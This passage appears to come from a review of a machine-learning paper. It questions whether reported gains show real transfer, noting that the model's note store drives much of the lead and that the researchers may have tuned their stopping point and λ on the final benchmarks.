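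Those gains are better evidence of transfer than a higher development score would be, but not all of them come from the training data. The system also builds a store of notes that the model consults while it works. Without the notes, the lead shrinks to about 0.4 points for the annotated data and disappears for the raw logs. The scores that the researchers plot for different numbers of rounds also match the averages on the three final benchmarks, so those benchmarks may have influenced the decision to stop after three rounds, and perhaps the choice of λ. If so, they were an implicit target for the researchers even though GPT-5.4 never used them.
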